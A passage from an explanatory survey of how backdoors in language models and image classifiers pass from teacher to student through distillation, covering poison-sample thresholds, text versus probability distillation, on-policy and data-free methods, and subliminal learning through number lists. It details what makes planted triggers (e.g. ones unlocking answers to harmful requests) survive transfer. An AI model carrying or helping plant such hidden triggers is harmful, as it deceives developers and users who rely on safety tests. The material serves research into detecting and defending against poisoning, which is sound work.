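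Evidence from ordinary training suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more clean text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

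They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. But every dataset included as many harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, as harmful requests with it, which helped the model tell the two apart.

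The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varies widely between experiments. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however small the clean set was.

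The clean examples in those runs had a different effect, keeping the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors had an FTR of at most 2%, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model in which both counts matter. It estimates the fraction $L$ of the target behaviour that a model shows when the trigger is present:

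$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent training's tendency to keep the model close to its starting point. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, with $q = 1$.

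| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poisoned share | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,850 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 1,500 | 28,500 | 5% | 0.49 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 0.03 |

The first two rows have the same poisoned share but very different results. When there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term in the denominator is close to zero and $L$ depends only on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found. Without any such data, even 1,500 poisoned examples have little effect. The formula is only a rough guide, because in some of the experiments a very large number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

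These results don't establish a safe limit on triggered prompts in distillation. The threshold also depends on the training signal, since 150 triggered prompts were enough to implant the backdoor in the Qwen student with a teacher but not without one. Distilling on a larger corpus with the same 150 triggered prompts would test whether their number or their share of the data matters.

### A clean teacher with poisoned images

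An attacker can also poison only the transfer data, leaving the teacher clean. The ordinary attack adds a trigger and a false label to some images, but those labels conflict with the teacher's correct answers.

Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) measured this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their paper, *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, is another version of the work by Ma mentioned earlier. When the student learned only from labels, the ordinary attack's ASR was above 80%. The ASR fell as the teacher's outputs got more weight in the loss, and it was close to zero when the student learned from the teacher alone.

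An attacker can make a clean teacher give wrong labels by altering some of the student's training images. Small, deliberate changes that a person would barely notice can make an image classifier misclassify an image. Each poisoned image combines such changes with a visible trigger, and the teacher assigns it to the attacker's chosen class. The student repeatedly sees the trigger with that class and learns to associate them. Afterwards, the trigger alone activates the backdoor in the student, while the teacher remains clean.

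With this method, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 stayed above 70% at every weighting. On CIFAR-10, the most effective versions of the method reached at least 99%, even when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. A student trained without poisoned images classified only 3% of triggered images as the target class.

The smallest amount of poisoned data Wu and colleagues added was copies of 10% of the images in one class, about 500 images or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data. This gave an ASR of about 75%. In a separate comparison, shrinking the student from 11 million to 3 million parameters lowered the ASR only slightly, to about 90%.

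However, the experimenters checked that the actual teacher misclassified each poisoned image, so their results assume an attacker with access to that teacher, which is a demanding requirement. The attack's success also depended heavily on how the images were altered, and one well-known method produced an ASR of only 6% when the student learned from the teacher alone.

The tests covered only small photographs, and the students were weak classifiers. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was mostly between 75% and 82%, while the same type of network usually exceeds 90% on this dataset. A fully trained student might be either more or less vulnerable.

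## Does it matter how the student copies the teacher?

A student may be trained on only the teacher's text, on its full probabilities or even on its internal activations. The choice matters most when the transfer data doesn't contain the trigger. In tests of that case, students trained on text picked up almost none of the target behaviour, while those trained on full probabilities sometimes picked up much of it. Once a few prompts contain the trigger, text is enough to pass the behaviour on, although on-policy distillation seems to pass on more.

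### Text and probabilities on clean prompts

Mansurov and colleagues compared training students on a teacher's text with training them on its output probabilities, using the same prompts for both. They fine-tuned two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B (from Google's Gemma 4 series), to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present. They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one.

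They made a separate teacher for each of four triggers. Three were the rare strings "BadMagic", "86465" and "19152". The fourth consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the prompt. De Muri and colleagues designed this type of trigger to survive distillation. All the teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

The transfer data was 3,000 unpoisoned questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Some students trained on the teacher's answers as plain text, while others trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The table shows how often each student refused triggered prompts, with the results for the three rare strings averaged.

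| Student | Common words, text | Common words, probabilities | Rare strings, text | Rare strings, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% | 2.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% | 1.2% | 22.2% |

Before distillation, these models refused 2.19% of triggered prompts on average. Students trained on text or number sequences refused 1.72% on average, so training on text had no measurable effect.

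Most combinations of student, trigger and method had only one training run, so small differences in the table mean little. But in all 16 combinations of student and trigger, the students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused more often than those trained on text, which is very unlikely to be chance.

### How can probabilities pass on a backdoor without the trigger?

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. De Muri and colleagues also used logit distillation on clean prompts, and their students did not acquire the "BadMagic" backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, students whose prompts never contained the trigger had a selectivity of about zero.

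The argument about absent triggers assumes that the backdoor doesn't change the teacher's outputs on clean inputs. That was not true of Mansurov and colleagues' teachers. About half of the teachers' fine-tuning examples were refusals, and the teachers refused 2% to 5.5% of prompts that had no trigger. The models they were fine-tuned from had refused at most 1.5%.

The teacher's probabilities show such a change more clearly than its text does. Suppose the backdoor makes the teacher refuse an ordinary prompt one time in a thousand. About three of 3,000 sampled answers would be refusals, and a student trained on the text could easily learn nothing from them. A student that matches probabilities is trained on the small chance of a refusal at every prompt.

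This could explain why a student becomes more inclined to refuse, but not why it refuses mainly when the trigger is present. The Gemma-4B students refused about 44% of prompts with a rare string and only 3% to 4% of the same prompts without it. They may have learned the teacher's rule, or they may have become so inclined to refuse that any unusual string could make them do it.

Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts only with unaltered ones, so their tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Control strings like those in *Inherited or Learned?* would help to do so.

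Some answers suggest that the students were reacting partly to the oddness of the prompts. In 14 of 60 refusals on rare strings, Qwen3-1.7B students named the string itself as the problem. One declined to write a database query containing "BadMagic" because it isn't valid SQL, and another took "19152" for a mistyped year. The three common words also made prompts ungrammatical, and students often replied that they didn't understand the question. The original models answered the same prompts normally, so distillation did change how the students responded. But the 85.5% may overstate how much of the teacher's rule the student acquired.

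De Muri and colleagues may have found no transfer because their teachers' target behaviour was to answer harmful requests, and Alpaca contains few of those. A refusal, by contrast, can begin the answer to any prompt, so a teacher's increased tendency to refuse can appear in its output on every Dolly question.

### Why exact matching gave every student 0%

Mansurov and colleagues first counted a refusal only if it contained the teacher's target sentence word for word. By that measure, every student scored 0%, including the Gemma-4B student that another language model later judged to refuse 85.5% of the time.

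The students refused with different wording from the target sentence. Many used a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request", while the target mentioned an AI assistant without the capability to follow the instruction. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation when comparing the two didn't help, because a single different word still prevents a match.

This is probably because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only at positions within the training answers, nearly all of which are ordinary. It can learn that an answer might begin with an apology, but it gets little training on how the teacher's refusal continues, so it completes the refusal with phrases it has already learned.

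Mansurov and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the exact sentence on triggered prompts. They reported the average log-probability per token, which the table converts to a typical probability per token.

| Model | Original model | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7% | 11% | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemma-4B | 4% | 25% | 56% |
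| Gemma-2B | 1% | 22% | 37% |

The teachers' figure was close to 100%. Training on text also made the sentence more likely, but it didn't lead to more refusals. The teachers occasionally refused clean prompts, so the training text may have contained a few copies of the sentence. These figures for students cover only triggered prompts, so they don't show whether the trigger contributed to the increase.

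A judge model can have the opposite problem and count too many answers as refusals. Mansurov and colleagues found that their judge's refusal rates for the teachers, which used the exact sentence, were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. Its labels also matched a human's on 98% of 50 randomly chosen answers. However, it couldn't distinguish an inherited refusal from an honest reply to a garbled prompt.

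The choice of measure may also explain part of the disagreement with *Inherited or Learned?*. That study also counted only the exact target sentence, so it could have missed differently worded refusals from students that had seen no triggered prompts. Having a judge score the saved answers would show whether it did.

### Four methods with the trigger in 2% of prompts

Fu and colleagues compared four distillation methods when some prompts contained the trigger. The teacher was a backdoored Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was the original version of the same model. The trigger was an uncommon word that fitted naturally into the prompt, and it was meant to make the model answer harmful requests.

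For a fair comparison, every student started from the same weights and trained for 150 updates on 9,600 prompts, about 190 of which contained the trigger. The amount of text per update was also about the same for every student.

Three of the methods trained the student on text fixed in advance. Sequence distillation used only that text. Ordinary logit distillation added the teacher's full probabilities with a forward KL loss, and offline reverse-KL distillation used the same text and probabilities with a reverse KL loss. On-policy distillation also used reverse KL, but the student wrote the text.

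| Method | ASR | FTR | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 |
| Sequence | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 |
| Ordinary logit | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 |
| Offline reverse KL | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 |

On-policy distillation had the highest ASR by more than 27 points. This seems to be because the student wrote the text it trained on, since offline reverse KL (last row) used the same loss on fixed text and had only half the gap. Feedback on the student's own writing may help a backdoor the same way it helps useful skills, but the comparison doesn't show how.

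The on-policy student's high FTR is a drawback for an attacker. On average, the student answered about 16% of harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test might reveal that something was wrong. The rate varied a lot, however, with a spread almost as large as the average.

Sequence distillation and ordinary logit distillation differed by only 5 points, which is within the reported spreads. Training the student on the teacher's full probabilities, rather than only its text, therefore made little difference in this test, though it had a large effect on clean prompts.

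Fu and colleagues compared the four methods on only one pair of models and one target behaviour, but they tested on-policy distillation on four pairs, the largest of which had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. At 0.5% exposure, the ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, backdoors that flipped the label in a sentiment test had an ASR above 90% in every pair, and a backdoor that made the model write like a pirate reached 69% to 77%.

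### Does text pass on backdoors or not?

Mansurov and colleagues found that training a student on the teacher's text did not pass on the backdoor, while Fu and colleagues got an attack success rate of 56.7% from text alone. The results differ because Fu and colleagues included the trigger in 190 prompts, while Mansurov and colleagues included it in none. When the trigger is absent, the teacher's answers don't show the target behaviour, apart from a few false alarms. Many of its answers to triggered prompts do show it, and the student learns from them much as it would from an attacker's poisoned examples.

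| Experiment | Prompts with the trigger | Text | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues, rare strings | none | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, common words | none | 1.1% | 57.5% |
| Fu and colleagues, ordinary logit | 2% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| *Inherited or Learned?*, Qwen, appended trigger | 5% | 62% | 95% |

The target behaviours and scoring differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

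A developer who distils from text has good reason to expect a student without the backdoor if the trigger never appears in that text, but it is hard to check whether the trigger appears without knowing what it is.

### How the teacher's probabilities teach the rule

In on-policy distillation, the student can learn a harmful answer that it has neither read nor written. Fu and colleagues explain this by comparing the teacher's probabilities for the next token $v$ with and without the trigger. They keep the request's meaning and the answer so far the same, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

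$$\delta(v) = \ln\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}$$

Here $q_T$ and $q_C$ are the teacher's distributions with and without the trigger. A positive $\delta$ means the trigger makes the teacher favor that token.

Let $p$ be the student's current distribution. The reverse-KL loss is $\sum_v p(v)\ln\big(p(v)/q_T(v)\big)$ with the trigger, and the same expression with $q_C$ without it. When we subtract one from the other, the $\ln p(v)$ terms cancel:

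$$\Delta \ell = -\sum_v p(v)\,\delta(v)$$

The gradient of this difference with respect to the student's logit $z_v$ is:

$$\frac{\partial \Delta\ell}{\partial z_v} = -p(v)\big(\delta(v) - \bar\delta\big), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the trigger raises the logits of tokens whose $\delta$ is above the student's average. For example, suppose there are only three possible first words in the answer to a harmful request, and the student starts with the probabilities the teacher gives them when the trigger is absent.

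| First word | $q_C$ and $p$ | $q_T$ | $\delta$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | +0.35 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.77 | −0.23 |
| Well | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.12 |

The average, $\bar\delta$, is −1.80. Training lowers the logit for "Sorry" and raises the other two. This happens even if the student's own answer begins with "Sorry", because the teacher assigns a probability to every possible first word.

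Fu and colleagues confirmed that the student can learn the backdoor without writing harmful answers itself. When they removed all harmful answers from the student's text before the teacher scored it, the attack success rate (ASR) still rose with trigger exposure in much the same way.

They then changed the teacher's probabilities directly, in four pairs of models at 2% exposure. In the first intervention, they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities with and without the trigger and used the result for both versions of a prompt. In the example, the student would see 0.53 for "Sorry", 0.35 for "Sure" and 0.12 for "Well", whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. The ASR fell substantially, and the difference between triggered and clean prompts almost disappeared.

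The second intervention kept the differences at full size but swapped them in half of the prompt pairs, so the trigger came with "Sure" in some pairs and "Sorry" in others. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some settings the student showed the target behaviour more often without the trigger than with it.

The first result is almost guaranteed, since a student can't learn the backdoor from a teacher that gives the same probabilities with and without the trigger. The second is more informative because the probability differences remained. The student acquires the backdoor only when those differences consistently point in the same direction. Fu and colleagues later used this finding to build a defence.

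### A few triggered prompts, repeated many times

On-policy distillation can also pass on a backdoor while making the student look safer. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers that developers might use to train a student to refuse harmful requests. These teachers reliably refused such requests but answered them when the trigger was present.

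When the student was the same size as the teacher, adding triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones at a rate of 3% gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 67% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and 50% for a 7-billion one. Without the trigger, both students answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, less than their original versions did. Students smaller than their teacher needed more triggered prompts. A 1.5-billion student with a 3-billion teacher had an ASR near zero at a rate of 3%, about 20% at 5% and 98% at 10%.

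With lower exposure, the backdoor often appeared late in training. Luo and colleagues extended the runs to 16 passes through the data.

| Teacher and student | Exposure | Earlier ASR | ASR after 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B and 3B | 1% | near zero after 8 passes | 67% |
| 7B and 7B | 1% | rose mainly in the last two passes | 27% |
| 3B and 1.5B | 3% | near zero after 8 passes | 81% |
| 7B and 3B | 5% | near zero after 4 passes | 87% |

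At 1%, only ten prompts contained the trigger, but 16 passes over the data exposed the student to them 160 times in total. Exposure as a share of the data is therefore not very informative unless we also know how long training lasted. A developer who tested the first student after eight passes might wrongly conclude that it resisted the backdoor. The two smaller students, however, stayed near zero at 1% for all 16 passes.

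Luo and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because the loss covers only some of the vocabulary. Many developers limit it this way because using every token takes a lot of computation. One method uses only the token that the student generated, and another uses the student's most likely tokens, 16 in these experiments. The teacher's higher probability for "Sure" directly raises the student's only if "Sure" is among the tokens used. At first, the student's probability for "Sure" may be too low for it to be included, so the teacher's probability has little effect.

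In the 3-billion-parameter pair at 1% exposure, the overlap between the teacher's and student's likely tokens grew slowly for eight passes and then faster, just as the attack success rate began to rise. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because successful learning would also increase the overlap. In most settings, the backdoor also appeared earlier when the loss used the student's 16 most likely tokens than when it used only the token the student generated. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student at 5% exposure, it appeared several passes earlier.

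### Matching internal activations

Feature-based distillation can pass on a backdoor that leaves a trace in the teacher's internal activations, even when the teacher's final outputs look normal. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tried three backdoors, each of which ties the trigger to the network's internal features in a different way:

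- **CKD** adjusts the trigger until it drives chosen neurons in the teacher towards a fixed value. Its designers intended it for feature-based distillation.
- **The latent backdoor attack (LBA)** ties the trigger to activations in the middle of the network.
- **The hidden trigger backdoor attack (HTBA)** uses poisoned images whose features closely resemble those of the target class.

They distilled the teachers into students with several different architectures. The table gives the range of the students' ASRs on four image collections.

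| Images | CKD | LBA | HTBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94–96% | 74–77% | 21–24% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93–96% | 72–78% | 19–24% |
| Flower-17 (flowers) | 76–82% | 71–80% | 16–17% |
| ImageNet | 55% | 50% | 6–7% |

Copying activations passes on some backdoors better than others. CKD and LBA mostly survived and HTBA mostly didn't, although all three involve internal features. The exact percentages are less certain than this pattern, because the paper reports two ASRs for CKD on the same CIFAR-100 pair, 96% in one set of results and 90% in another.

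Chen and colleagues also measured how much the activations varied on 100 randomly chosen images. The variance was typically at least 30% higher in backdoored models than in normal ones. A student trained to match those activations could copy some of this extra variance.

The experiments didn't include distilling the same teachers through their output probabilities alone, so they don't show that activations pass on more than outputs do. A trigger fine-tuned against one image classifier can also fool others that have no backdoor. Testing a clean teacher's student on the same triggered images would show how much of the attack's success came from distilling the backdoored teacher.

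## Can a backdoor pass through synthetic or unrelated data?

A developer who wants to distil a teacher may not have its training data, often because the data is private. Data-free distillation substitutes artificial inputs or inputs from another domain. In tests on image classifiers, these substitutes passed on several backdoors that real clean images did not, even though nobody had put a trigger in the substitutes.

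A language model can also pass some traits to a student model through text unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. This usually works only when the teacher and student come from the same base model, and most demonstrations have involved simple preferences. In a 2026 experiment, part of a backdoor passed to students this way.

### How replacement images can activate a backdoor

One approach uses a generator, a second network that produces images. Training adjusts the generator $P$ to produce images on which the student's probabilities $S(x)$ differ as much as possible from the teacher's, $T(x)$:

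$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\big]$$

The student then learns to match the teacher on those images, the generator finds new disagreements, and the cycle repeats.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) that this search can lead to the trigger. A fresh student doesn't respond to the trigger, so adding it to an image creates a large disagreement between teacher and student. The table gives probabilities for a hypothetical stop sign, in the order "stop", "speed limit" and "warning".

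| Image | Teacher | Student | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.04 |
| With the trigger | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 1.99 |

The trigger makes the divergence about 50 times larger, so training favors a generator whose images have trigger-like features, though the generator may not produce them.

Other methods use real images from outside the teacher's domain. One cuts patches from a single large image and uses them as the whole dataset. The teacher has no influence on these inputs, but some may resemble the trigger by accident. Hong and colleagues suggest that this resemblance is more likely to affect the teacher's predictions because the teacher has low confidence on such images. In a clean photograph of a truck, strong truck features can outweigh a faint resemblance to the trigger, but a random patch may have no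 strong features of any class.

The linear model from earlier shows how inputs that only faintly resemble the trigger could transfer the backdoor. Suppose one such input has $t = 0.2$ instead of 0. The teacher, $y = x + 5t$, outputs $x + 1$, while a student with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ outputs $x$. The gradient on $b$ is $(x - (x+1)) \times 0.2 = -0.2$, so training raises $b$. If $t$ varies independently of $x$ across the inputs, the student can match the teacher on all of them only when $b$ reaches 5. The student would then learn the full rule from weak activations, although a real network may not extrapolate as accurately.

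### Ten backdoors without the original data

Hong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this risk. They planted ten backdoors in small CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 10% of the training images. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student, once on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and once with each of three data-free methods. Zero-shot knowledge transfer (ZSKT) uses a generator, as described above. Contrastive model inversion (CMI) also searches for images on which teacher and student disagree, but adds other goals to improve the images. The third method uses patches from a single image.

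The table gives each model's ASR, with ZSKT as the data-free method.

| Backdoor | Teacher | Student, ZSKT | Student, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid pattern | 99.9% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| Trojan, 3×3 square | 98.7% | 96.8% | 1.7% |
| Trojan, watermark | 100% | 93.9% | 11.1% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 74.4% | 4.3% |
| Trojan, 8×8 square | 99.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| BadNets, square | 97.8% | 37.8% | 9.1% |
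| Clean-label | 94.3% | 17.5% | 2.1% |
| Invisible, L0 | 99.6% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Invisible, L2 | 100% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Sig | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Three backdoors passed through ZSKT almost intact, and another two still worked on more than half of triggered images. With clean images, no student's ASR exceeded 11.1%. These students classified only about 75% of ordinary images correctly, so a trigger that did nothing would have an ASR of about 3% if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The three values between 9% and 11% are higher, so a trace of those backdoors may have survived, or the triggers may have made the images harder to classify.

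The number of backdoors that reached the student with an ASR above 90% also depended on the data-free method, ranging from three to eight of the ten across the three methods. The watermark backdoor reached 99.0% through CMI and 100% through the image patches. The square BadNets pattern reached only 37.8% through ZSKT but 95.9% through CMI. CMI produces better-looking images, so visual quality does not protect the student from backdoors.

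Hong and colleagues observe that the triggers that failed tend to be spread across the image, but the watermark and Blend triggers are also spread out and had ASRs of 93.9% and 74.4%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The teacher's architecture seems to matter too. When Hong and colleagues replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one, the grid pattern's ASR after ZSKT fell from 96.9% to 4.6%, while the student's clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 84.2%. A developer therefore can't predict the risk from the trigger alone.

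Results were more consistent on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, where every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tested passed through ZSKT. The grid pattern had an ASR of 99.5% after ZSKT, compared with 0.3% after distillation on clean images. The researchers suggest that the low variety of images within each class increases the risk.

One test of whether the replacement images activated the backdoor used a simple classifier trained to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones. When applied to the teacher's outputs on image patches, the classifier flagged a larger share as triggered for the watermark backdoor, which transferred, than for the invisible L0 backdoor, which did not. This supports the idea that the replacement images accidentally activated the backdoor, but the same test on generated images gave no clear pattern, so the explanation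 is plausible but unconfirmed for generators.

### Learning about owls from numbers

In Hong and colleagues' main tests, the students were smaller than their teachers, so they couldn't have started from the same weights. A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can also learn the teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student, which shared the teacher's base model, then named owls as its favorite animal more often.

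The preference did not pass between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a skill can also pass between models with the same base through unrelated data. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. Training a student with the same base model on these answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the unmodified model's answers scored 26.6%.

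When the student was a Nemotron model instead, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

Transfer usually requires a shared base model, but not always. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer of preferences between different base models. Such transfer has been stronger when the training data was ordinary answers instead of numbers, but those answers can contain subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often spot.

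### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that covers a very small amount of training. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta$ that lowers its loss on some task. The teacher's outputs on an unrelated input then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights.

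The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on that unrelated input. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, its first step is:

$$\delta = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta$$

To see whether this step goes in the same direction as the teacher's, we take their dot product:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\Delta^{\top} J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The dot product can't be negative. Since $\Delta$ lowers the loss on the teacher's task, a small student step whose dot product with $\Delta$ is positive lowers it too, even though the student was never trained on that task.

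For example, suppose a model has two weights. Its preference for owls is $3w_1 + w_2$, and its output on a number task is $w_1 - w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by $(0.3, 0.1)$, which raises its preference for owls by 1.0 and its number output by 0.2. The student learns only to match the teacher's number output. Gradient descent changes the student's weights by $(0.1, -0.1)$, which closes the gap of 0.2 and also raises its preference for owls by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, a fifth of the teacher's increase.

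Now suppose a student from another base model has a liking for owls of $w_1 + 3w_2$ instead. The same change in weights would lower that liking by 0.2. Without shared starting weights, the student's training step need not increase its liking for owls.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the argument applies only close to the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. The argument also doesn't show how much of the trait the student will acquire.

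In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. This training also changed the extra outputs because all 13 depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

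Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of training steps, the student's update also pointed slightly towards better digit classification. The average cosine similarity between the student's gradient and the gradient for digit classification was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

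Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each update that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the students matched the extra outputs just as well. This is good evidence that the small overlap caused the learning, at least in a small network.

### Why a backdoor is a harder case

Mansurov and colleagues expect subliminal learning to work less well for backdoors than for general preferences, because a preference can influence a teacher's outputs on many kinds of input, while a backdoor is supposed to change them only when the trigger is present. Their student models trained on number sequences did not acquire a backdoor.

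If the backdoor leaves the teacher's outputs on number lists unchanged, $J\Delta$ in the formula above is zero, and so is the student's step. In practice those outputs usually change a little, so the student may still move slightly towards the backdoor. To acquire the backdoor properly, the student must learn both the target behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

### French answers to female names

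Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a model answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no name and English answers. They trained three teachers this way, which on average answered 95.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of the others in French.

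Each teacher continued 200,000 short lists of numbers. The experimenters removed continuations that the unmodified model would also have given. Of the rest, they kept the half whose probability the backdoor training had raised most, about 90,000 lists. For each teacher, they then trained a student from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on these lists. They counted only tokens that can appear in a list of numbers, so the training signal contained no names or French.

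After 16 passes through the data, the students answered in French at these rates:

| Run | Names from teacher's training | New female names | New prompt wording | Male name or no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 0.0% |

The last column makes this convincing evidence of a backdoor, because students with a general leaning towards French would also have answered some prompts with male names in French. The results for new names suggest that the students learned something about female names in general, not just a list of names.

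The students also learned more of the rule than their answers show. Dubiński and colleagues measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, increased the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. The increase averaged 42.1 for the teachers and 12.0 for the students. A model starts answering in French only when French becomes more likely than English, so a student can learn much of the rule and still have an ASR of zero.

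### The training choices behind the result

Several choices in this experiment favored transfer, such as keeping the lists most characteristic of the teacher. A developer would have no reason to select data that way, but an attacker who publishes a dataset might.

The way the models trained had a large effect. Both teacher and student used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A lower rank gives each addition fewer directions in which to change the model. In the main experiment, the additions had rank 8 and applied only to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Other settings gave much weaker results:

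| LoRA settings | French answers to female names |
|---|---|
| Rank 8, attention layers only | 23.5% |
| Rank 1, all layers | 3.5% |
| Rank 8, all layers | at most 1.0% |
| Rank 8 teacher and rank 32 student, all layers | below 1.0% |

Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting LoRA to the attention layers is unrealistic, although training on the teacher's probabilities is realistic. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern for simple preferences. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time. A student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

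That doesn't make full training safe, because Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthens the effect. Full training needed far more lists than rank-2 LoRA, and repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones. A large distillation project could supply that much data, but its data would be much more varied than lists of numbers.

The backdoor could also pass through text without the teacher's probabilities, but this took far more data. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as in the main experiment. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. The rate stayed at 0.0% on all other prompts.

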